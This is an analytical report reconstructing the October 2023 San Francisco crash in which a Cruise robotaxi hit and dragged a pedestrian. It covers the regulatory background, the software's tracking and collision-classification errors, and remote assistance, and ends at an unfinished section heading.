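# The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, October 2023

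## Cruise, its driverless cars and its regulators before the collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk near 5th and Market Streets in San Francisco. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi also hit her and stopped, then began a programmed pull-over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging.

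The fullest public account of the case is a filing that Cruise (2024) made with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state body that issues permits for paid passenger service. It contains reports by two outside firms. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, working for Cruise and GM, reviewed Cruise's dealings with regulators and the press in a report completed on 24 January 2024. The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired, investigated the technical causes in a report of 12 December 2023. Exponent relied on data and interviews that Cruise supplied, and the public copy omits long passages of confidential business information.

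### The company and its service

Cruise started in San Francisco in 2013. GM bought it in 2016 and held about 79 per cent of its holding company at the time of the collision, though Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise largely ran itself. Cruise opened a driverless ride-hail service in the city in September 2021 and began to charge for rides in June 2022. In a filing that December, Cruise (2022) reported nearly five million miles of driving in total, over 600,000 of them with no human driver. It had given more than 10,000 driverless rides under its permit for paid driverless service, and passengers had paid for over 4,000 of them. By then it also had permits for Phoenix and was working towards a service in Austin.

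### How the car drove

The car was a small electric hatchback built on the Chevrolet Bolt platform. Cruise added an automated driving system (ADS), made up of the sensors, computers and software that drive the car without a human.

The ADS worked in stages. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) scanned the surroundings. Perception software used the measurements to identify objects, assign each one a class such as car or pedestrian, and follow it over time under its own number, creating a running record called a track. A prediction model then estimated where the tracked objects would go next. Exponent describes the model as based on "end-to-end deep learning", which means that it learned patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules for how pedestrians walk. Planning software used those predictions to choose the car's path, for instance by yielding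 or adjusting course, and the controls carried it out through the steering, motor and brakes.

Each stage mostly depended on the one before, so if perception lost track of a person or got her position wrong, the error carried into all later stages. It is harder to tell what the cameras and lidar each contributed, because most of Exponent's description of sensing and perception is missing from the public copy.

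### Where a car without a driver stops

A driverless car needs a default response when something goes wrong, because it has no human driver to look around and choose where to leave it. Regulators call the state it should enter the minimal risk condition. The California DMV's rules in the *California Code of Regulations*, as worded in 2023, defined this as "a low-risk operating condition" that the vehicle would resort to automatically when the driving system failed, or when a human driver did not respond properly to a request to take over.

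SAE International, the engineering association whose document J3016 supplies the common vocabulary for automated driving, uses "minimal risk condition" in a more modest sense. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and one of the closest readers of the two reports, points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the SAE condition is only a "stable stopped" state that should reduce the risk of a crash. It need not be the least risky option available, and J3016 expressly leaves safety out of its scope. His point matters because the phrase sounds like a guarantee, yet a car can meet the definition while stopped in a bad place. California's wording covered the car's final state but not the movement that led to it.

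Cruise told the CPUC that its cars could reach the condition either by pulling over at the nearest safe spot or by making a controlled stop in the lane. The choice depended on how much the car could still do and how urgent the situation was. Cruise added that in most cases the car would first leave high-risk areas such as intersections.

Cruise also treated stopping in traffic as the last resort in its ranking of faults, a scale of five "degraded states" that it published in November 2022 and that Exponent reproduces. A car in state 1 needed servicing but could finish its shift. In state 2, it finished the trip under tighter limits and returned to the depot. In state 3, it pulled over at the side of the road. In state 4, having lost part of the main driving function, it slowed gradually while steering out of places like intersections. It stopped quickly in its lane only in state 5, when it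 had lost the main driving function entirely.

### What remote assistance could do

Cruise's remote assistance team were contractors in Arizona, perhaps 700 or 800 miles away by Koopman's estimate, who watched a queue of cars in need of help. Nobody supervised a car continuously or did its moment-to-moment driving from a distance. When the software could not find a way forward, at a blocked road for example, it opened a call within seconds and an adviser picked it up. The adviser could see the feeds from the outward-facing cameras and the lidar map, confirm what an object was, and help the car get around it. A smaller group with extra training could also change the car's autonomous state, instruct it to pull over, lock or unlock the doors, and sound the horn.

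The car generally acted before humans responded. Cruise's filing describes one exception. If the sensors detected someone in a front seat, the car would not operate until an adviser had authorised it. Cruise therefore had the technology to make a car wait for human authorisation.

How much responsibility such a team has for safety is disputed. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman criticizes the industry's position that remote staff have no safety role because they only give hints on request. He regards it as a way to avoid accountability for removing safety drivers too soon. Cruise's own description partly supports him, since a person who confirms an object's identity for the software influences what the car does next.

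### Who regulated what

Two state agencies and one federal agency had real power over these cars. The city had very little.

The DMV decided whether a driverless car could use public roads. It issued permits for testing and for deployment, meaning service to the public. It also approved the operational design domain, which is the streets, hours, speeds and weather in which the system was designed to work. Cruise received its deployment permit on 30 September 2021. On 15 December 2022 the DMV extended the domain to all of San Francisco, at any hour, at up to 35 mph. The DMV could suspend or revoke the permit if it judged the vehicles unsafe.

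The CPUC regulated Cruise as a passenger carrier, deciding whether it could charge fares and requiring a passenger safety plan. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) leaves assessment of the car's technical ability to the DMV and repeats an earlier rule that a DMV suspension also automatically suspends a carrier from the CPUC's deployment programme. Cities could enforce the vehicle code and their own ordinances but could not cap the number of driverless cars or keep them out of downtown at rush hour. When Los Angeles asked the CPUC to recognise local permitting powers, the commission refused.

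The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicle defects and recalls at the federal level. It treats an automated driving system (ADS) as "motor vehicle equipment" under the Safety Act, so a fault in driving software can lead to a recall, just as a mechanical fault can.

NHTSA also collects crash reports under a Standing General Order that it first issued in June 2021. The version in force at the time of the collision, NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), took effect on 15 May 2023. If a crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user (a person on the road outside a vehicle), the company had to report it within one day and update the report within ten, as NHTSA later summarised the rule. Less serious crashes had a new five-day deadline, according to a client alert by the lawyers Walters and Watkins (2023).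 The Quinn Emanuel report also lists a 30-day report for the October collision. With a one-day deadline, a company may have to submit a written account while its engineers are still working out what happened.

### Stalled cars and the summer of 2023

In December 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise cars that had become immobile on the road (NHTSA, 2022). It was worried about passengers who had to get out there, and about other drivers, who might swerve into oncoming traffic or a bike lane to get past. It also feared that the cars would delay emergency crews. The agency had heard of multiple incidents but did not know the total number.

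Between 29 May and 31 December 2022, callers to 911 reported 92 separate unplanned stops by driverless cars in San Francisco, and the city told the CPUC that the "large majority" were Cruise's. The count excludes stops that nobody reported to 911, and the city complained that the state did not require companies to report such stops. City agencies also described Cruise cars delaying buses and light rail, obstructing a fire department vehicle on its way to an emergency, running over a fire hose and driving into an emergency scene.

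All this gave Cruise good reason to want its cars out of the traffic lane, in addition to the ordinary risk that another vehicle would hit a stationary one. According to the Exponent report, the software could pull a car over after a collision in order to bring it, if possible, to a minimal risk condition "away from active traffic". Complaints about stalled cars may have shaped that rule, but this is an inference. Exponent reviewed Cruise's documents on the design intent behind the permitted pull-over areas, but the public copy of the report does not reveal what they contained. Cruise had put its general preference for pulling over in writing by the end of 2022, so the disputes of summer 2023 can at most have reinforced it.

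Formally, those quarrels were about fares. In December 2022, Cruise had asked the CPUC to let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. It could already offer free driverless rides anywhere in the city at any time, but it could charge for them only in part of the city, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. City transport officials called the technology "not ready for unconstrained commercial deployment" in a letter of 31 May 2023 reported by Transport Topics. The president of the police officers' union sent a separate warning in June. The commission postponed the vote twice while it sought better data from Cruise and its competitor Waymo on stalled cars and on cars that had driven into fire scenes, according to ABC7 News' *Cruise, Waymo get green light to give paid rides 24/7*.

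On 10 August the CPUC approved both companies' requests by three votes to one. The division of powers worked against the city. The commission agreed that unplanned stops and bad encounters with first responders were hazards, and conceded that near misses might be early signs of something worse. But it assessed whether Cruise's passenger safety plan was complete and reasonable, and its programme rules set no minimum standard of performance on the road. Cruise had argued that the DMV was responsible for the cars' technical performance and the city for traffic violations.

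The CPUC dismissed the city's incident reports as "anecdotes" that were not robust enough to change the outcome. It was also unpersuaded by the city's calculation that Cruise cars had a much higher rate of injury collisions than human drivers. That doubt was reasonable, because the calculation covered only six months and an estimated 790,000 miles. But the commission's own confidence also rested on limited evidence. Cruise had reported five collisions, none with injuries, under its driverless deployment permit since June 2022, and that permit covered only part of its driving. The CPUC set no limit on fleet size and left better data collection to a later rulemaking.

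Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, called the decision "a huge milestone" for the industry. The city filed motions to stay the decision (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares*, 2023).

A week after the vote, late on Thursday 17 August, a Cruise car and a fire truck collided at an intersection. The Cruise car's passenger went to hospital with injuries that the company described as non-severe. Cruise said that buildings at the corner had hidden traffic coming from the side (Tech Brew, 2023). Another Cruise car was in a collision in the city that same week. The DMV said that it was investigating the recent incidents and asked Cruise to take half its fleet off the road. The DMV's statement, which Delouya quoted for CNN, used the word "requested", although *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (Hull, 2023) reported an order.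 The request came from the state, not the city. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night, KQED reported. The reduction was to last until the DMV had finished its investigation and Cruise had taken "appropriate corrective actions to improve road safety".

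## The collision, second by second

The best evidence of what happened comes from the Cruise car's own cameras and sensors. The Exponent report times each event from the moment the car's front bumper first touched the pedestrian, and Koopman merges the report's several timelines into one. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2024) objected that the public versions of the Exponent and Quinn Emanuel reports are inaccurate and incomplete, but did not identify a specific error in the timing.

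### From the red light to the first stop

The car, which Cruise had named Panini, had no passengers. At 4:33 that morning it had requested recalibration of its right front camera, and by noon technicians had cleaned the sensors and completed the tests. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed to the crash.

The car first detected the pedestrian 38.3 seconds before it hit her. It was heading south on Cyril Magnin Street, which becomes 5th Street on the far side of Market Street, and was slowing for a red light. She was on the sidewalk to its right. The software correctly classified her as a pedestrian and began tracking her. She crossed Market Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal while the car came to a halt. She then waited at the far corner. A Nissan Sentra was stopped at the same light as the car, in the lane to its left.

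The light turned green about 10 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, and both cars moved off. At 7.9 seconds before impact, she stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, again against the signal. By Koopman's reading of Exponent's graphs, the Cruise car was then doing about 5.5 mph. She took 2.6 seconds to cross its lane, and by then it had reached about 13.5 mph. She continued into the Nissan's lane and stopped 4.7 seconds before impact, with northbound traffic in front of her. The video shows her waving or signalling, possibly to the northbound drivers, and she did not appear to look left towards the Nissan.

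The Nissan hit the pedestrian at 21.7 mph without braking, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The Cruise car was slightly behind the Nissan in the next lane, travelling at 17.6 mph. She stayed on the Nissan for about 1.7 seconds, first on its hood and then tumbling onto its roof. The Nissan's driver steered left across the centreline. About a second after hitting her, the Nissan swung back to the right and carried her towards the Cruise car's lane. She came off it 1.17 seconds before the Cruise car hit her.

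In Exponent's summary, the Nissan's brake lights came on a tenth of a second after the Nissan hit the pedestrian, but in its detailed analysis they came on a tenth of a second after she came off the car. The later time matches the video frames Exponent describes.

The pedestrian landed face down in the left part of the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car hit her. The car was then 21.5 feet from the point of impact, traveling at 18.4 mph and still accelerating. It reached 19.1 mph before the software sent steering and braking commands, 0.25 seconds ahead of impact, and it hit her at 18.6 mph.

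One of Cruise's remote assistance operators described the impact differently. According to notes from interviews Cruise held in mid-October, the operator saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV". Quinn Emanuel could not interview the operator to check this. Koopman concludes that the pedestrian was at least partly on the hood before the car ran over her, but according to Exponent, she was on the road before the bumper touched her.

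The left front wheel ran over her 0.23 seconds after first contact and triggered the anti-lock brakes. The car stopped at 1.78 seconds, with its bumper ahead of the Nissan, which had also stopped. If the car slowed steadily, it covered about 24 feet between the impact and this stop. Its average deceleration was 0.44 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object, and the peak was 1.17 g. The car stood still for less than a tenth of a second. Its collision detection system had already misclassified the impact as a side collision, so it then began to pull over.

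### How the software lost her

Until the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the perception software had classified her correctly and tracked her as the same person for more than half a minute.

The first failure was in how the car used its predictions. About 4.8 seconds before the second impact, the paths it predicted for the pedestrian and the Nissan were consistent with the two colliding. But the software compared each path only with the Cruise car's own. It predicted that neither was likely to enter the car's lane, so it detected no conflict and the car kept going. According to Exponent, the ADS did not account for the possibility that the Nissan might hit her. Exponent counts the failure to anticipate that she might end up in the car's lane as a contributing factor in the collision.

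The second failure was in tracking the pedestrian. Within a second of the Nissan hitting her, the software could classify and follow her only intermittently. According to Koopman, it lost track of her 2.0 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. It last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before that impact, too late to help. The reason is uncertain because the public copy of the Exponent report omits the detailed analysis of this phase. One plausible explanation is that a person tumbling over a moving car doesn't look or move like someone walking, and is hard to distinguish from the car.

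The ADS was left with an unknown object that it could not track accurately, though it still detected that something occupied the road ahead. The software's collision check predicted an imminent collision at 0.41 seconds, and the car sent the commands to brake and steer 0.16 seconds later. It was responding to "occupied space", without identifying what was there as the person it had been tracking.

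Braking for occupied space is a sensible fallback, because a car should avoid hitting an object even if it cannot identify it. But this braking starts late, because an occupied patch of road, unlike a track, has no history from which to predict movement. Once the track failed, the software had no working record that a person had just been hit a few feet away. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) describes this as the car in essence forgetting her.

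Koopman argues that the car could have taken any of three events as a warning of danger nearby. The pedestrian stopped in a traffic lane, the Nissan hit her, and the Nissan then braked hard. The car had tracked her up to the moment of that impact. In remarks he quotes from the Quinn Emanuel report, some Cruise staff called tracking a pedestrian through this kind of impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Following her through the air would have been hard, but Koopman's criticism does not depend on the car doing that.

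He also notes that no component failed. Based on Exponent's evidence, the car had what safety engineers call a "functional insufficiency", meaning that it worked as built but could not cope with the situation it met.

### Could the car have stopped in time?

Exponent calculated that, given the delay in the brakes, the car had to request braking no later than 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid hitting the pedestrian. She landed in its lane at that moment, and the car requested braking 0.53 seconds later.

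To stop from speed *v* within distance *d*, a car needs a steady deceleration of *v*²/(2*d*). At 0.78 seconds the speed was 18.4 mph, or 8.23 metres per second, and the distance was 6.55 metres (21.5 feet). The car would have had to brake at 8.23² ÷ (2 × 6.55), or about 5.2 metres per second squared, which is 0.53 g.

The table applies the same formula to three other moments. The results are this report's calculations from published speeds and times, not Exponent's findings. The longer distances are estimates that add the distance the car covered before 0.78 seconds to the 21.5 feet that remained then.

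| Braking takes hold | Speed | Distance left | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 s before impact, as the Nissan hits her | 17.6 mph | about 77 feet | 0.14 g |
| 1.9 s before, as the Nissan swings back to the right | 17.6 mph | about 51 feet | 0.20 g |
| 0.78 s before, as she lands in the lane | 18.4 mph | 21.5 feet | 0.53 g |
| 0.25 s before, as the car sends its commands | 19.1 mph | about 7 feet | 1.8 g |

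The table assumes the brakes respond instantly. A delay of 0.2 seconds would raise the braking needed at 0.78 seconds before impact from 0.53 g to about 0.7 g. That is hard braking, but well below the 1.17 g peak the car recorded after the impact. By 0.25 seconds before impact, it was too late to avoid her by braking.

The second row matters most for whether the crash was avoidable. The robotaxi could have waited a full second after the Nissan hit the pedestrian, until the Nissan turned back towards it, and still stopped in time with less than half the average deceleration of its actual stop. Cruise could fairly say that the danger seemed to be moving away during that second, because the Nissan first veered away from the robotaxi's lane.

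This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's conclusion that the collision "may not have been avoidable", even if the ADS had reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. Exponent calculated that the car had about 2.1 seconds after the Nissan's impact to request full braking. The word "may" leaves room for doubt about whether any software would have recognised the danger that quickly, but there was enough road to stop in. Cruise dropped the qualification when it released the reports, saying in a statement quoted by TipRanks that its car "unavoidably struck her".

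Exponent accepts that a brake request between 0.78 and 0.25 seconds before impact might have made the collision less severe, but it did not calculate by how much. By this report's own calculation, if the car had begun braking at 0.7 g half a second before impact, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 8 mph instead of 18.6.

Cruise gave a more flattering account in a blog post of 24 October 2023, which the CPUC analyst Kong (2023) put on the record in *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause*. Cruise said the car had responded within 460 milliseconds, "faster than most human drivers", and had braked aggressively to minimise the impact. Cruise did not specify in the post when the 460 milliseconds began or ended, and the figure does not match the 530 milliseconds between her landing and the first commands in Exponent's timeline. Braking before impact slowed the car by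 only half a mile an hour. As Koopman notes, the car did not brake harder than 0.5 g until after it had hit her.

The same post reported a simulation in which a Cruise car in the Nissan's place detected and avoided the pedestrian. This result may well be right, since she had been in plain view and the software had tracked her correctly, but it is irrelevant to whether the real Cruise car, one lane over, could have stopped.

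### Would a human driver have done better?

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It used published research on how long drivers take to notice a hazard, decide what to do and start to act. Attentive drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average when they expect a hazard, and about 2.0 to 3.0 seconds when an unexpected one appears at night. Exponent added 1.1 to 1.2 seconds for braking to a stop.

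The conclusion is clearly right for a driver who noticed her only when she landed in the lane. Even the fastest of these reactions takes longer than the 0.78 seconds available, so the driver would have hit her without braking. The same is true of a driver who was surprised to see her come off the Nissan at 1.17 seconds.

A driver who saw the Nissan hit her could have stopped in time by reacting within roughly 2.4 seconds. Comparing the 3.1 to 4.2 seconds needed to react and brake with the 2.9 seconds available makes stopping look harder than it was, because a car braking steadily to a stop covers only about half the distance it would at constant speed. By the text's arithmetic, a driver at 17.6 mph who reacted in 2.0 seconds would have needed about 67 feet to stop, and had about 77. A driver who took 3.0 seconds to react would have reached her before braking.

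A quick driver who saw the first impact and braked immediately could have stopped before reaching the pedestrian, but many others would not have. Exponent says that some reasonable drivers would have recognised that they had to respond to the Nissan's impact, and that some of those would have braked or swerved. Others might have missed it because of glare, because the windscreen pillar blocked their view, or because they did not expect it.

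Koopman objects that Exponent judges the car by two different standards. Exponent justifies the car's acceleration towards a pedestrian by citing the software's confidence in its prediction, but defends the failure to brake in time by comparing the car with a human, who could not have reacted that fast. He thinks the second comparison conflicts with the industry's case for these cars, which emphasises better sensors and superhuman reactions. The objection is strong here because the car, unlike a human driver, had no windscreen pillar blocking its view and did not need two seconds to recover from surprise.

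### Accelerating towards a person in a crosswalk

Koopman also objects that the car accelerated before the Nissan hit anyone. It sped up throughout the 2.6 seconds that the pedestrian was in its lane, and more than doubled its speed.

Koopman cites section 21950(c) of the California Vehicle Code, which requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a marked or unmarked crosswalk to exercise all due care, and to reduce speed or take any other action "as necessary to safeguard the safety of the pedestrian". He italicises the requirement to reduce speed and calls the car's behaviour inconsistent with the rule, though elsewhere in the paper he says only that it "potentially violated" the rule.

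In Cruise's defence, the car correctly predicted at 7.7 seconds, almost as soon as the pedestrian stepped off the kerb, that its lane would be clear by the time it arrived. When the Nissan hit her, she had been out of the Cruise car's lane for 2.4 seconds and the Cruise car had still not drawn level with her. The wording of the law also helps Cruise, since it allows for actions other than slowing and requires them only "as necessary". Many human drivers would have pulled away the same way.

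Even so, the extra speed left the Cruise car less time and distance to respond to anything its prediction had missed. Koopman gives the example of the pedestrian noticing the Nissan and suddenly running back towards the sidewalk, across the Cruise car's path. In the actual crash, by this report's own rough calculation, she would have landed more than 40 feet ahead of the Cruise car instead of 21.5 if it had held its speed of 13.5 mph from the moment she left its lane, for as long as she remained in the road. It would then have had over two seconds to respond instead of 0.78.

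The decision to keep accelerating probably mattered as much as the slow braking, whether or not it broke the law. NHTSA, the federal regulator, had a similar concern about Cruise's cars more generally and opened an investigation into whether they were "not exercising appropriate caution around pedestrians in the roadway".

### Fault and the missing driver

The San Francisco police completed their collision report on 6 October 2023. According to Quinn Emanuel, it cited both the Nissan's driver and the pedestrian for violating the vehicle code, and found the driver "most at fault". The police based this on statements, video and physical evidence from the scene. They cited the driver for failing to yield to a pedestrian, which falls under a different part of the section that Koopman invokes against Cruise. They also cited the driver under the law on drivers involved in collisions that cause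 injury.

Quinn Emanuel wrote that the accident would never have happened without the hit-and-run driver. Koopman accepts this as "narrowly true" but considers it incomplete, because a driverless car will inevitably meet dangers that other people create and must respond to them reasonably. The police finding establishes who was mainly to blame for starting the crash, but not whether the Cruise car drove well enough once the danger was in view.

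Police said in a statement reported by Good Morning America that neither the Nissan nor its driver was at the scene during their investigation. Their leads included a 14-second video of the Nissan from a Cruise contractor, according to notes that the technology writer Dan Luu published on the Quinn Emanuel report. The Cruise car's cameras had also recorded older damage on the Nissan's passenger side, including a cracked front hubcap, a bent fender and a side mirror hanging loose.

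Cruise said in its post of 24 October, reproduced by Kong, that it had helped the police identify the vehicle but that the driver was "still at large". There is no known later public report that the driver was identified or arrested.

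## Why the car pulled over with a person underneath

The Cruise car stopped 1.78 seconds after first contact, with the pedestrian beneath it, and moved off again at 1.83 seconds. Exponent calls this second movement an "outermost lane stop", a manoeuvre meant to stop the car in the lane nearest the side of the road. The alternative, an emergency stop, would have kept the car where it was. The software chose between the two using a short series of automatic estimates about the impact, and it got the location of the impact wrong.

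### How the software chose a response

The collision detection system looked for contact with any part of the car's exterior. In the published text of the Exponent report, the steps run as follows:

1. Data from the car's systems and from collision-detecting hardware crossed a threshold. Exponent calls the threshold "dynamic" and says that it took several streams of data into account, presumably so that a pothole or hard braking would not count as a crash.
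2. The system registered a potential collision.
3. It estimated what the car had hit and where on the car the impact was. It recognised only two kinds of object: motor vehicles and other large objects, or vulnerable road users and small objects. The impact could be at the front, the rear, the left or the right.
4. It assigned a severity level according to how likely an injury was. A lower number meant a greater risk, which is the reverse of the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale, a standard ranking of injuries.
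5. It selected a stopping manoeuvre to match.

Cruise said in a recall report that NHTSA published in November 2023 that its cars would pull over out of traffic after many collisions, and stop and stay where they were after others. The response depended on the other road users involved, the location of the impact and how severe it seemed.

The public copy of the Exponent report gives the order of these steps but is too heavily redacted to reconstruct the decision. It omits the names of the main inputs, the description of the hardware, some of the variables that affected severity, and the passage on how impact location affected it. Also missing are the titles of three tables in this part of the report that may have matched severity levels to responses, and most of the later analysis of the software's behaviour after the impact. Readers of the public copy therefore can't tell whether a side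 impact with a person always led to a pull-over, or whether the impact also had to be light or the speed low.

The conclusion therefore rests largely on Exponent's summary. Exponent's engineers examined the car's data frame by frame and read the documents that set out how the car should respond to collisions. They also had the root cause analysis that Cruise had completed before they started. Exponent acknowledges that it did not have time to evaluate every relevant aspect of the software.

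Cruise had already given NHTSA the same explanation in its recall report, where it wrote that the ADS "inaccurately characterized the collision as a lateral collision". The admission is somewhat credible because Cruise had little reason to invent a defect in its own software, but it does not independently confirm the explanation, since both accounts depend on Cruise's data.

### A frontal impact recorded as a side impact

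The car first touched the pedestrian with its front bumper. The collision detection system located an impact using the object tracks from just before it.

At that moment, the lidars that supplied the tracks had almost no view of her. She was on the road immediately ahead, where, according to Koopman, the car's body blocked much of their view. Exponent found that only her raised leg was visible to them, bent up and out towards the adjacent lane. Without consistent detections, the track no longer matched her real position and put her beside the car. The system therefore recorded a side impact, presumably on the left, where the adjacent lane was.

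The ADS recorded a side impact even though it had better information, which showed an obstacle in front of the car. A fraction of a second earlier, it had begun to brake for occupied space there. It could brake without a track, but its collision detection system needed one, and the track of the pedestrian had become unreliable. Exponent does not explain in its published text whether the collision detection system could also have used the occupied-space data.

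The location of the impact affected the car's estimate of its severity. Side impacts were ranked lower, plausibly because a person hit by the front of a car can end up underneath it, while a person who touches the side of a passing car more often ends up next to it. Moving off would then usually be less dangerous after a side impact. In this case, the car classified the collision as a side impact, which led to what Exponent calls "a less severe collision response", the outermost lane stop.

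The software had also stopped reliably recognising the pedestrian as a pedestrian, but this did not change its response. The collision detection system treated everything other than a motor vehicle or large object as a vulnerable road user, including objects that the ADS could not classify. Exponent therefore concludes that the intermittent classification did not contribute to the second movement.

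The two errors are easy to confuse. On 24 October, Jeff Bleich, Cruise's chief legal officer, wrote to a colleague that the DMV's main concern was that the car "did not distinguish between a person and another object under its carriage" and so went into a minimal risk condition. According to Exponent, labelling the pedestrian correctly would not have changed the car's first choice as long as the car still tracked her at its side.

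Exponent's finding about classification concerns only one input to the collision protocol at the moment of impact. Koopman points out that the car had recent data showing that another vehicle had probably struck a pedestrian and that the software had then lost track of her. If the collision detection system had used that history, there would have been good reason to treat the unknown object as an injured person on the ground. He argues that this alone should have prevented the car from moving again without human approval.

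### The mislabelled lane edge

The choice of an outermost lane stop did not in itself require the car to move, because the car was already in the outermost lane. It had stopped between the Nissan on its left and a bike lane on its right, which flexible posts separated from traffic. Exponent wrote that the car's position "satisfied the location requirement" for the manoeuvre.

The ADS relied on a semantic map, a stored map that labels road features such as lanes and their edges. The map mislabelled the edge of the outermost lane, so the ADS did not accept the car's position as a place to stop, and the car set off to find another. The bike lane between the last traffic lane and the kerb may have contributed to the error, but this is a guess, as the published text does not explain how the error arose.

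Exponent attributes this error to a fault in how the map described the road. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, a news summary of the findings, calls it a "location error", which could suggest that the car had misjudged where it was.

Exponent treats the side-impact error as the root cause of the second movement and the map error as a contributing factor. But by Exponent's own description, the movement required both errors. An emergency stop would have kept the car in place regardless of the map, and with a correct map, the car should have completed its pull-over without moving.

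The ranking makes more sense as a judgement about how widely each error could cause harm. A system that misjudges the side of an impact could do so anywhere, while a wrong map label affects cars on one stretch of road. The recall report published by NHTSA describes the defect broadly, as a risk that the car could respond wrongly after hitting a pedestrian who was low down in front of it. Relying on the map would also be unwise, since Koopman calls mapping errors inevitable and says that any system of this kind has to cope with them.

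### From the first stop to the last

The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second. The table shows the main events from when its wheel ran over the pedestrian, timed from first contact.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over the pedestrian |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to its first stop |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to move again |
| 3.4 s | The left side camera shows her leg around the left rear wheel |
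| 3.8 s | The traction control system records an event |
| Within 5 s | Remote assistance connects |
| 5.8 s | The car enters a degraded state |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to its final stop |

The car reached a maximum of 7.7 mph but took seven seconds to travel the 20 feet, an average of about 2 mph. Fox Business reports that it travelled the 20 feet at 7.7 mph, but that would have taken less than two seconds.

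The pedestrian's body was part of the reason the car pulled over. Exponent attributes the event at 3.8 seconds involving traction control, the system that limits wheelspin, to her "physically resisting the motion of the vehicle". From Exponent's graph, Koopman estimates that the left front wheel was spinning at perhaps 20 mph, far faster than the car moved at any point during the drag. The car continued for another two seconds before any fault response began.

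A check on the car's own condition eventually ended the drag. Sensors measured how much each wheel turned. When a car moves roughly straight ahead, all four wheels should turn by about the same amount, but the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. By 5.8 seconds, the accumulated difference had put the car into a degraded state, one of Cruise's ranked fault levels. The car had not been in a degraded state before the collision.

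The ADS treated the effects of the pedestrian under the car as a fault in the car. It briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them after the impact. The response depended partly on luck, because the same check might not have detected a problem if her body had caught on the underside without interfering with the wheels.

The drag could have been much longer. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise chief executive Kyle Vogt reportedly told senior colleagues the next day that it was good the car had stopped after 20 feet, when it detected interference with its tyre. Otherwise, Cruise's software could have kept the car moving for up to 100 feet, or a whole block, to find a suitable spot. At 7.7 mph, another 80 feet would have taken about seven seconds. Koopman lists the degraded state among the few things that went right, because it prevented a longer drag.

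Koopman disagrees with Exponent about what the degraded state made the car do. Exponent describes the result as an "immediate stop", but the car took another three seconds to come to rest. Koopman says the state called for "gradually slowing to a stop", which is the wording Cruise used for degraded state 4, and only state 5 called for a quick stop.

The timing supports Koopman. Even if the car was still travelling at 7.7 mph at 5.8 seconds, it needed an average deceleration of only about 0.12 g to stop in three seconds, compared with the 0.44 g it averaged in its first stop. With gentler braking, the car drags a person underneath considerably farther. From 4 mph, for example, a steady three-second stop covers about 9 feet, while a stop at 0.44 g covers little more than 1 foot. Slowing down gently is a reasonable way to handle a mechanical fault in traffic, and the software had no indication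 of any other problem.

When Cruise explained the sequence to DMV officials on 16 October, its notes used the term "minimal risk condition" for both of the car's responses. The collision triggered the first, which pulled the car towards the side of the road. The second, with the pedestrian already underneath, brought the car to its final position. By then she was largely under the rear of the car. According to Koopman, who cites the Quinn Emanuel report, her legs stuck out at the left rear and the tyre was on top of at least one of them.

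### What remote assistance saw

Remote assistance connected to the car's video and audio within five seconds of the impact, according to Koopman's timeline. By then the car was already moving again, without human approval.

Within seconds of the impact, the car also sent the team in Arizona a three-second video of the collision. In the notes from Cruise's mid-October interviews, one operator described seeing the pedestrian flung onto the hood and said, "You could see and hear the bumps." Another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel did not learn of the two operators until after Cruise's mass layoffs in December. One then declined an interview and the other did not respond.

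Koopman concludes that the team "seemed to know of the dragging essentially immediately". The notes make this plausible but do not quite prove it. Each operator saw a person being hit or a car moving after a crash, but neither remark shows that the operator realised the pedestrian was under the moving car. Quinn Emanuel connects the bumps with the car's later movement in its recommendations, but they could equally have come from the front wheel running over her before the first stop.

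The information that reached the remote assistance centre in Arizona was good enough for someone studying it to detect the dragging. In the early hours of 3 October, Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, looked at technical data from the centre, including a computerised recording of the car's direction and path. He deduced that the car might have moved one or two car lengths with the pedestrian trapped underneath.

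Later that morning, a NHTSA official asked Wood whether remote assistance could detect that the pedestrian was trapped, and then whether the sensors could. He answered yes to both. His answer about the sensors was true only in a limited sense, because the left side camera recorded her feet and lower legs throughout but the software never recognised what they were.

Even an adviser who understood the scene at once would have had little chance to shorten the drag. If remote assistance connected at the five-second mark, less than four seconds remained before the final stop. Exponent allows a driver two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and an adviser would also have had to send a command over a data link. No one was already watching the car for such an emergency.

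According to Cruise's notes from 16 October, the advisers gave input after the car's final stop, too late to prevent the pullover. They confirmed the collision and spoke with first responders through the car. The responders repeatedly told them to keep it parked, power it down and make sure it would not move.

### Who judged the collision to be minor?

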